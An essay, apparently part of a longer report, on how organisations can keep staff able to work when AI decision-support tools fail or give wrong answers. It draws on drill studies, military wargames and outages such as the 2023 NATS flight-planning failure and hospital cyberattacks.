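Some evidence suggests that people can learn from a tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which those with AI and two months' experience did about as well as those without AI who had more than six months' experience. That comparison alone can't separate what the agents had learned from the help the tool was giving them.

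Liu and colleagues recommend giving less experienced workers an occasional task without AI to find out whether they are learning or falling behind. A single test of the three officers would show only that all of them were too slow. The organisation would also need their earlier results, ideally from before the tool was introduced.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Even if all these losses are real, critics of manual practice can reasonably argue that some skills are not worth keeping. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which AI improved detection whatever the doctor's skill. If patients are better off with AI, a doctor's unaided performance matters mainly when the AI isn't working.

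A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose AI raises detection by eight percentage points, about the average in the 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, but lowers unaided detection by six points and is unavailable for 1% of procedures. In 10,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 790 more patients with AI and miss them in about six more when it was unavailable. The benefit would be much smaller if Budzyń and colleagues are right that some of those eight points come from doctors getting worse without AI.

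Unaided skill also matters when the AI is running but gives wrong answers. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said a biased system could make its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

Margondai and colleagues recall that Plato had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful, and that similar worries greeted the printing press and the calculator. They argue that AI is different because it can also take over judgement, whereas the calculator took over arithmetic and left people to judge what to do with the result. The distinction is fair, but it is a stronger reason to preserve people's judgement than to preserve their ability to do every task that AI now does.

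A skill is worth regular practice if staff would need it before the decision window closes and no substitute, such as another person, a separate tool or a sheet of paper, would be available in time.

| Skill | Needed within the window? | Substitute in time? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciding which facts would change the decision** | Yes | No | Practise it |
| **Noticing that two reports conflict** | Yes | No | Practise it |
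| **Understanding a Spanish-speaking emergency caller** | Yes, within seconds | Only a tested second tool or a bilingual colleague | Keep a Spanish speaker on shift if there is no tested tool |
| **Translating a long report** | Seldom | A translator, the next day | Let it go |
| **Remembering the format of an order** | Yes | A printed template | Let it go |

Whether a substitute is adequate depends on how much time staff have. A phone interpreter was adequate for the crisis cell but would join too late to help the dispatcher. A second tool counts as a substitute only if it is unlikely to fail along with the first. Staff also need some skills while the tool is working, such as noticing when its summary conflicts with a report.

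Military judgement easily meets the test, because an officer can't look it up on a printed sheet. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the CSET paper urging the armed forces to use AI well beyond targeting, discussed the subject in Foreign Affairs in August 2026. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), a notice of her essay, she examines how AI could affect decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training.

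Using AI decision support in training may be the greater risk, because officers who train with it from the start could remain novices at unaided work and have no earlier skill for a refresher course to restore.

The two questions work only for failures that planners can foresee, and people who want staff to stay in practice worry most about the ones they can't. They could reasonably respond by favouring skills that are useful in almost any failure. An agency that can spare only an hour a month should use it to practise picking out the important facts and spotting conflicting reports, and rely on the template for formatting.

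## Whether drills prepare people for a real failure

An hour of practice a month is worthwhile only if people can use what they learn in a real failure. Experiments with pilots suggest that predictable drills prepare people well for the next drill but less well for an emergency, so the design of a drill matters at least as much as how often people do it.

### Four kinds of drill

A fallback has to fit noticing, switching and manual work into the time left. Each common kind of drill tests only part of that.

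| Drill | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop discussion** | People talk through a failure around a table | Gaps in the plan, such as a missing deputy or an old phone number | How long anything takes, or whether anyone would notice |
| **Announced AI-off shift** | Staff work without the tool for a period they know about beforehand | How fast and how well they work by hand | Noticing and switching, since nobody has to do either |
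| **Unannounced removal** | The tool stops in the middle of a task | How long the switch takes, and how much staff know about the situation without the tool | Whether they would notice a wrong answer |
| **Planted errors** | The tool keeps running, but the organisers have altered some of its answers | How many errors staff catch, and how quickly | How well they work by hand, unless the tool then stops |

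A tabletop discussion takes little effort and should come first, because it can catch basic errors, such as a plan that names a deputy who left last year, before anyone runs a timed drill. Its weakness is that it can hide how long a step takes. Someone can say "We'd call an interpreter" in two seconds, but doing so took 20 minutes in the example of the minister's call.

A shift without the tool, announced in advance, gives realistic figures for manual work, though they may overstate how well people would perform in a real outage. People who know the tool will be off on Thursday can read the background on Wednesday and put their best writer on duty. If the tool is turned off without warning, they start with only what they already know, as they would in a real outage.

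Drills with planted errors take the most work. Someone has to change the tool's output before staff see it, make the change believable and keep a list so that every false claim can be removed afterwards. In a drill for a translation tool, a bilingual colleague can play an emergency caller while an organiser changes one street name in the English translation. The drill is scored by how long the dispatcher takes to get the right address.

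### Meeting the failure in training

The best evidence for planting errors in drills comes from a laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis, which students could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 23 students in their analysis that the diagnostic aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of ten faults during training. In a later test, it worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

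When the aid missed another fault later in the test, just 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it. They had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from the training. A drill can therefore be useful simply because it lets people experience the aid's first failure, the one they are most likely to miss, when nobody can get hurt.

Experience also seems to work better than explanation for this kind of error, since explanation did not help Skitka's students.

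But the benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students acted on it, split almost equally between the two groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. Staff who practise only for outages therefore shouldn't expect to get better at catching false claims, and practice with false claims may not help them notice what a summary leaves out.

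In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar system, in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed this diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (4.5%). Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

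Five of those 11 students had opened all the information they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but four of the five could not correctly recall what it showed. An organiser who records only whether staff opened the source document would credit them with a check that achieved nothing. Organisers would do better to stop people occasionally and ask what the document said.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training can make errors much rarer without preventing them all, so this conclusion conflicts with these results less than it seems to. In both experiments, some students still made errors after experiencing a failure.

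A more serious limitation for planners is that students in the Berlin study experienced the practice failure and the test failure on the same day, usually within a couple of hours. We therefore can't tell whether a drill would still help six months later.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a notice from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment in which Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. The notice gives no error rates, so the size of the drop is unclear.

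Geven blamed drills that never let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its different forms. Similarly, a duty officer who has practised only with a blank screen and an error message may not recognise a failure in which the tool answers normally but has stopped receiving new reports.

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise. Researchers in the Netherlands later tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Every pilot practised 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on. The researchers mixed the failures for the other ten, varied the timing and the wind, and at first told them only that something would go wrong.

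In the test, pilots flew a circuit from an unfamiliar airport, during which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four of the other eight lost control of the aircraft.

The difference is striking for about half an hour of flying, and the varied practice took no longer than the predictable practice. But the groups were small, and the test came soon after the practice. The pilots with varied practice seem to have handled the engine failure better, but they were no quicker to name it, at about 22 seconds compared with 20 or 21.

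The pilots also faced a fault that neither group had practised, in which the airspeed indicator showed a speed that fell gradually further below the real one. Varied practice made no significant difference, and the pilots who identified the fault took about two minutes on average. This fault was the experiment's closest equivalent to a silent error, because the instrument kept giving plausible readings. With ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Still, staff who want to catch wrong answers should practise with varied wrong answers rather than assume that practising for outages will prepare them.

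### Which skills survive stress

Organisers also have to decide how stressful to make a drill. LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, put 22 paramedics through a calm scenario and a stressful one. Hou and colleagues cite this study for the claim that people still complete rehearsed checklist steps under stress, but with 22 participants it could easily have missed a modest decline in those steps. The paramedics' overall ratings were worse in the stressful scenario.

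The paramedics' written records also got worse after the stressful scenario. They included more details that had never been part of it, though they did not leave out significantly more. A tired officer writing a brief by hand can likewise invent facts, as language models do, and readers may check the brief less carefully because a person wrote it. Organisers should therefore check the manual brief against the original reports as strictly as they check the tool's.

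Stress may impair teamwork more than individual steps. The review *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care* describes a trial in which anaesthetists carried out two simulated resuscitations. They scored significantly lower on skills such as teamwork and decision-making when the researchers added outside stressors. Paramedics told Hou and colleagues that in an emergency they fall "to the level of training". If that is right, staff should practise dividing up reports and correcting one another under pressure, as well as filling in the template.

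Surprise may be worse than stress alone. In a study of startled pilots, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that people can discard even well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The paramedics' checklists may have held up partly because they knew they were in a scenario and expected a patient in trouble. An announced AI-off shift removes the surprise, so doing well on one doesn't show that staff would remember the manual procedure when the tool stops without warning.

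### Exercises with current AI tools

Military staffs have begun to use language models in exercises, and some of the tools have made mistakes that the organisers did not plant. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a plan.

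The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this 30 minutes into the game, and even then one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In an exercise earlier that month, Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals left out Taiwan and the AI's output didn't mention it either, but the lead facilitator noticed. In a drill about omissions, the staff may overlook what is missing and the tool may not flag it, so the organiser has to know the full set of reports and decide beforehand which ones matter.

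Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They advise planners to make the models fail in training before using them for real operations, and to stop and work without the models whenever using them weakens the planners' understanding of the plan. Neither exercise tested that advice by taking the models away.

Evidence from companies is no stronger. In *Rethinking Business Continuity*, lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025) studied ten Italian firms that had used AI in crises. They observed simulations or reviews of past events at three of the firms but did not compare staff who had drilled with staff who hadn't.

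None of the studies described here measured whether AI-off drills make people better at briefing or translating when a real tool fails. The evidence for drills comes from studies of pilots and of students running a simulated spacecraft. A Senate bill would require a Pentagon study that could provide some of the missing evidence. An organisation can also collect useful figures of its own if it scores its drills properly.

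### A two-hour drill

Suppose a county emergency centre holds a two-hour flood exercise. Six staff use their briefing tool as usual, while three organisers send them about 80 invented reports. A manager plays the director, who must make four decisions, by minutes 45, 75, 95 and 115. Staff know it is an exercise but not that the tool will fail. The organisers alter the tool's summary at minute 30 and shut the tool down at minute 60.

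| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | The tool's summary gives the hospital 16 hours of generator fuel instead of six, and leaves out a report that the south road has flooded |
| 45 | The director opens a shelter at the south school |
| 52 | An officer opens the hospital's own report and corrects the fuel figure |
| 60 | The tool stops |
| 63 | The duty lead declares it failed and hands out manual tasks |
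| 75 | The director should decide whether to move patients out of the hospital, but waits for the brief |
| 84 | Someone sorting the reports by hand finds the one about the south road |
| 98 | The manual brief is ready, and counts on two ambulances that nobody has offered |
| 100 | The director decides to move the patients |
| 102 | The director makes the decision that was due at minute 95 |
| 115 | The director makes the last decision on time |

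The organisers should agree on the scoring rules beforehand, or they will be tempted to interpret them generously afterwards.

| Measure | When to start and stop counting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to notice** | From the failure until someone tells the team | Fuel figure: 22 minutes; missing report: 54; stopped tool: 3 |
| **Time to a usable manual brief** | From the stop until the director can decide without asking for more | 38 minutes |
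| **Errors that reached the decision-maker** | Errors still uncorrected when the director made a decision that depended on them | 2 |
| **Decisions on time** | Decisions made by the minute they were due | 2 of 4 |

The scores have to be read together because the shelter decision was on time but sent people to a school they couldn't reach by the south road. Only the last decision was both on time and free of known errors. Of the two errors that reached the director, one came from the tool and the other from the staff, so better software would have prevented only one of them.

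The most useful lesson from the hospital decision is that the staff should brief the most urgent decision aloud before anyone starts the full page. The brief took 38 minutes instead of the planned 30, but even a 30-minute brief would have arrived 15 minutes after the hospital decision was due. The staff had known the correct fuel figure since minute 52, so someone could have told the director in one sentence and then checked the ambulances.

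The 54 minutes recorded for the missing report makes the staff look better at catching errors than they were, because they found it only after the tool had stopped and they had to read the reports themselves. If the tool had kept running, they might never have found it. The organisers should therefore let the tool run to the end in some exercises. They should also record an unnoticed error as "not noticed" instead of leaving it out of the average, because otherwise a team that misses all the difficult errors will look faster than one that eventually finds them.

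A second team could do the same exercise with the tool working throughout. If that team made one of its four decisions late, the tool's failure probably accounts for only one of the first team's two late decisions. The other may have been late because the director is slow.

One exercise is too few to judge a team. A team that catches half of all planted errors has a one-in-four chance of catching both in an exercise with two. Organisers need several exercises with different errors to tell skill from luck, and they should reveal every planted error before people go home.

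### Objections to drills

The most common objection to drills is the staff time they take. A two-hour exercise with an hour of discussion afterwards takes nine people a total of 27 hours, and 15 hours of preparation brings that to 42. Four exercises a year would take 168 hours, or about 9% of a full-time post, so a centre with four shifts would need about a third of a post to train them all. Many organisations can spare that, but a small agency might manage only one full exercise a year, with tabletop discussions in between. It could also make its existing drills less predictable, since the Dutch pilots got much better results from varied practice without spending more time in the simulator.

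A drill can also endanger people if it disrupts real work. Nobody should take a translation tool away from a dispatcher during a real call, or plant an error in a brief that a commander will use. Unannounced removals and planted errors should be limited to simulations or replays of old reports. An announced shift without AI can involve real work if it takes place at a quiet time, the tool stays on standby, and anyone can end the drill without asking permission. Hospitals and emergency centres will probably learn less from these safer drills, but riskier ones could harm patients and callers.

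Some managers fear that staff who see the tool fail will stop trusting it when it is right. The Berlin experiments give this fear some support. A single wrong diagnosis early in the session sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students did not check less as their trust recovered. Those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report whether the early failure made students reject more correct diagnoses, so the managers could still be right.

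Organisers can measure whether drills make staff too distrustful of the tool by including exercises with no planted errors and counting how often staff reject a correct answer. They should also explain that errors are much more common in the drill than in normal use. Bahner and colleagues found that people distrusted only the function that had failed, which is some evidence that a drill about missing reports won't discourage staff from using the tool to find a document.

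The hardest objection to answer is that staff soon learn to expect the failure. If the tool fails at minute 60 every time, they will start preparing at minute 55. Organisers can vary the time, the kind of error and the decision it affects, and can run some exercises in which the tool works perfectly. But they can't hide that it is an exercise, and people who suspect a trick will check more than they do on an ordinary day. So if staff take 22 minutes to notice a false figure in a drill, the real plan should allow more than 22 minutes.

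## Whether manual work can carry the load

Staff who notice a failure, remember the manual method and have practised it can still have too much to do. An organisation with a fast tool tends to take on more work, and after a year or two the higher volume seems normal. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before it. Earlier, in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded some footage that nobody ever watched. Staff who lose such a tool can't expect to keep up the new volume by hand, however skilled they are.

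### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose a crisis staff receives 40 messages an hour and has four people to handle them. With an AI tool, they can clear 60 an hour. By hand, each message takes one person 20 minutes, so they clear 12 an hour.

growth of the backlog = 40 − 12 = 28 messages an hour

After three hours, 84 messages are waiting. If the staff answer them in the order they arrived, the next to arrive will wait seven hours. The staff can handle only 30% of what comes in, so they have to pick out the most urgent 30% and leave the rest.

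Sorting also takes 20 minutes of every hour, at 30 seconds a message, so the staff answer one fewer message an hour. That is a small loss, but urgent messages don't arrive at a steady rate. If they arrive at random and average 12 an hour, more than 12 will come in during about four hours in ten. If they average eight, that will happen in about one hour in 16. The staff are therefore reasonably safe if a fifth of their messages are urgent, but not if nearly a third are.

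Clearing all 40 messages by hand would take 14 people, ten more than are on shift. The duty lead could instead call in four more people, who would arrive after an hour, or persuade senders to halve their messages from that point.

| Response after the first hour | Arriving per hour | Cleared per hour | Backlog after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40 | 12 | 84 |
| **Four extra people** | 40 | 24 | 60 |
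| **Half the messages** | 20 | 12 | 44 |
| **Both** | 20 | 24 | 20 |

In this example, halving the messages helps more than doubling the staff, but the backlog shrinks only if both happen. Once the tool returns, the staff can handle only 20 messages an hour beyond the new arrivals, so they need more than four hours to clear the backlog of 84. Real queues may be worse, because people who get no answer often write again.

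### Air traffic control by hand

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over most of the UK, lost the use of the software that prepares flight plans for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software confused Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, because both have the code DVL, and shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

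The software typically processed about 800 plans an hour in a busy period. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals because their usual job was to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

A store of processed plans covered the next four hours, so controllers could carry on working after the failure at 08:32. But the stored plans became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. NATS told the review that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, so a bigger store would not have helped much.

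NATS therefore restricted traffic before the store ran out. It agreed limits with Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe. Staff used most of their manual capacity to update flights already in the air.

| Time | Limit for UK airspace |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 flights an hour |
| 12:20 | 60 flights an hour |
| 13:00 | 30 flights an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last of them |

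NATS (2023) explains that it started limiting traffic at 11:00 to avoid overloading controllers from 12:30, when the stored flight plans would run out. The limits had to begin early because they worked by delaying departures. They could not hold back most of that day's eastbound transatlantic flights, which had already taken off when the software failed.

NATS found no air traffic safety events during the failure, and the review found no reports of any resulting from it. The failure did cause cancellations and delays. About 2,000 fewer flights than forecast used UK airspace that day, and another 575 left late, by nearly two hours on average. The review estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million.

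The review panel asked NATS whether more manual staff could have kept traffic moving. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra people during the seven busiest months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million annually. It also argued that manual entry on that scale would produce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel accepted both objections but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

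On cost alone, the decision was more evenly balanced than it sounds. The money lost in one day would have paid for the extra staff for seven to nine years, and the software had been running for less than five years when it failed. But one failure is weak evidence of how often to expect another, and the extra staff would have prevented only part of the loss. The safety objection is stronger because hiring even more people would not remove it.

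Once the software was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. Staff still had to reconcile the many plans airlines had changed during the disruption, but they avoided the long backlog that the crisis staff would face.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have less control over their workload, because they can't send home the patients who most need care. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies, dealt directly with patients. Most of the services whose recovery they timed came back within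 six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

Tully and colleagues measured all this from outside the hospitals, so they couldn't tell whether staff had found a way to keep working, and they didn't measure what happened to patients.

Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, lost 45,000 computers that day. It cancelled all non-urgent visits and kept emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, the system's head of preparedness, Paul Biddinger, guessed that half the workforce had never really worked on paper. Moving information was also slow. Laboratory staff phone doctors with results when the computers are down, but with thousands of tests a day they "can't keep up", so runners carry written results around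 the hospital. A crisis staff could have the same trouble if it times the writing of the manual brief but not its delivery to six people in different buildings.

The health system has since printed boxes on its paper forms to prompt doctors for the drug, dose and time. It has also trained staff to use computers that keep essential records available without the network. In 2026 it had to return to paper when a network outage took down computers at more than 12 of its hospitals from about noon until the evening. WHDH (2026) reports that some elective outpatient procedures did not go ahead. One patient who had recovered enough to move to another centre had to stay because staff couldn't complete the electronic documents. Nobody has published figures on whether the new forms helped.

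New Zealand's public hospitals had at least four major IT outages in January 2026. In one, South Island staff lost access for more than 12 hours to records that tracked medication and laboratory results. In another, a week later, they used offline forms for several hours. Health New Zealand said that patient care continued safely, but an employee told reporters that nobody seemed to have asked staff how the outage affected patients, according to the Otago Daily Times. The agency's assurance is hard to check without that follow-up. The next month, a doctor lost some discharge summaries and had to rewrite them from memory, the Otago Daily Times reports. Redoing lost work adds to the backlog, and the second version may leave things out.

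The best evidence on patients comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared 163 American hospitals hit by 74 attacks with others in the same state but outside the same local market. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces the abstract of the published version. In the first week, the number of patients treated fell by 17–24%. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If three in 100 such patients would normally have died, that would mean about four in 100 died.

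Those patients were in a similar position to the aircraft already flying over Britain. Turning away new arrivals gives staff more time for the people already there, but evidently not always enough. The study can't separate the effect of overwork from that of missing records or broken monitors.

McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near an attacked one absorbed most of the displaced patients, with no evidence of more deaths among those they admitted. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result from hospitals next to an attacked one, where the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A single attack involves few cardiac arrests, so the true drop could be much smaller. But the two results could both be right, because an average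 across all patients can hide harm to the few who can't wait.

### What these failures show about AI tools

All of these were failures of ordinary IT, and none involved a language model. The hospitals also lost more than a crisis staff would if its briefing tool failed, because doctors couldn't open the records themselves, whereas a staff without AI summaries can usually still read the reports. The rise in hospital deaths is therefore probably a poor guide to the harm from losing an AI brief. These cases also show little about silent errors, because the staff knew their systems were down. They show nothing about how fast people write or translate without AI.

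They are more useful for planning capacity, because they show that software can work more than ten times as fast as the people who replace it, that stored results go out of date, and that work already under way needs attention first. When an AI tool fails, staff may be able to drop more tasks without harm than a hospital could, because a summary takes seconds to make and staff may ask for many that nobody needs.

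### Cutting the work safely

Before a failure, staff should rank their decisions by how much harm a delay would do and whether they can do the work by hand. These two criteria can conflict. When a cyberattack took Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts offline in 2026, the hospital diverted ambulances and cancelled chemotherapy, but continued surgery and treated walk-in patients, according to Boston 25 News' *Ambulances diverted, computers offline as Brockton Hospital deals with ‘cybersecurity incident’* (2026). Chemotherapy is important, but it can be dangerous to give without computers. Straw and colleagues describe attacks in which clinicians had to reconstruct doses from memory.

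They also describe a cancer service that ranked its chemotherapy patients during an attack, giving priority to those with organs at risk or worsening pain. A crisis staff could likewise rank individual messages within a category instead of dropping the whole category. It would need to set a time to review each message it postpones, because a report may be safe to leave for one hour but not for five.

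The next step is to stop producing things that few people use, such as routine summaries, background papers and second versions of the same update. Managers can identify these on an ordinary day by asking who used the ones produced the day before. If they wait until the tool has failed, every department will probably insist that its product is essential.

Staff can also reduce the number of incoming messages. Suppose the 40 messages come from ten offices that each send four an hour. If each office instead sent one combined report an hour, each report might take 30 minutes to handle, compared with 20 for a single message. The four staff would then clear eight of the ten reports each hour, and the backlog would grow by two reports an hour instead of 28 messages. The offices must agree to this beforehand and keep a separate line for emergencies, since a combined report can delay urgent news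 by almost an hour. The duty lead should order the switch early, because each hour of delay adds another 28 messages to the backlog.

An organisation can also send work to a neighbour, if the neighbour has room and its own tools are working. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that rural hospitals under attack were four to seven times as far from the nearest unaffected hospital as urban ones were. Distance matters less for messages, but a neighbour that uses the same AI vendor may have lost its tool at the same time.

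Manual operation also needs a time limit. If the crisis staff can tolerate 42 waiting messages, the queue reaches that limit after 90 minutes. The duty lead then has to cut the inflow further, pass some work to another organisation or suspend a service. A holding action may give staff more time for an individual decision, but it won't shorten the queue.

Hospitals need a second plan for long failures. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that manual procedures last more than 24 days on average when a successful cyberattack forces hospitals to use them, which is eight times as long as the 72-hour test. Staff can skip breaks and stay late for a day, but for three weeks they need a normal rota and a reduced service. They also need time afterwards to enter the paper records into the system. Brockton Hospital began taking ambulances again on the Wednesday of the following week, while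 some systems were still offline, according to Boston 25 News' *Brockton Hospital taking ambulances again after cybersecurity incident*.

### When nobody can slow the inflow

Defenders can't limit how many drones and missiles arrive in an attack. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the analyst Aaron McLean said of Israel's missile defence that "no human team can decide in real time" what to intercept, with what and when. If 300 missiles arrived evenly over three hours, a single team would have 36 seconds for each, and attackers have good reason to send them in bunches. At that speed the software is close to making the decision itself, so this is an extreme case of decision support.

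An attacker choosing targets to strike has more freedom than a defender. Without Maven, it might have to return to about 100 targets a day. That would be a serious loss, but the attacker would still control the pace. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that a war without AI was possible but "less desirable", which is a fair description of the attacker's problem but understates the defender's.

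Mass casualties fall in between. A hospital can send some patients elsewhere, but injured people will keep arriving. During a ransomware attack in 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Silverdale, Washington, called 911 for help because they were "drowning" in patients, according to McGlave and colleagues.

There is a good case for practicing manual work in hospitals, because trained staff can sort the injured quickly using simple rules and record the result on a paper tag. Practice helps much less against missiles, because even the best crew is too slow to assess all of them. It could still prepare the crew to protect a few vital sites and accept that others will go undefended.

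For missile defence, the strongest fallback is a backup tool, provided it takes over almost instantly and doesn't share the main system's faults. NATS's backup took over immediately but failed on the same flight plan as the main system. The company uses different software in the main system and the backup for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but had judged this too expensive for flight-plan processing, where it could restrict traffic instead. A missile defence force doesn't have that alternative, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for different software.

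People who want to rely less on the tool have little to offer once missiles are in the air. Their advice has to be carried out beforehand, by building shelters, dispersing aircraft and setting a fixed order of sites to defend. These measures reduce the number of decisions that depend on the software and the damage a wrong one does.
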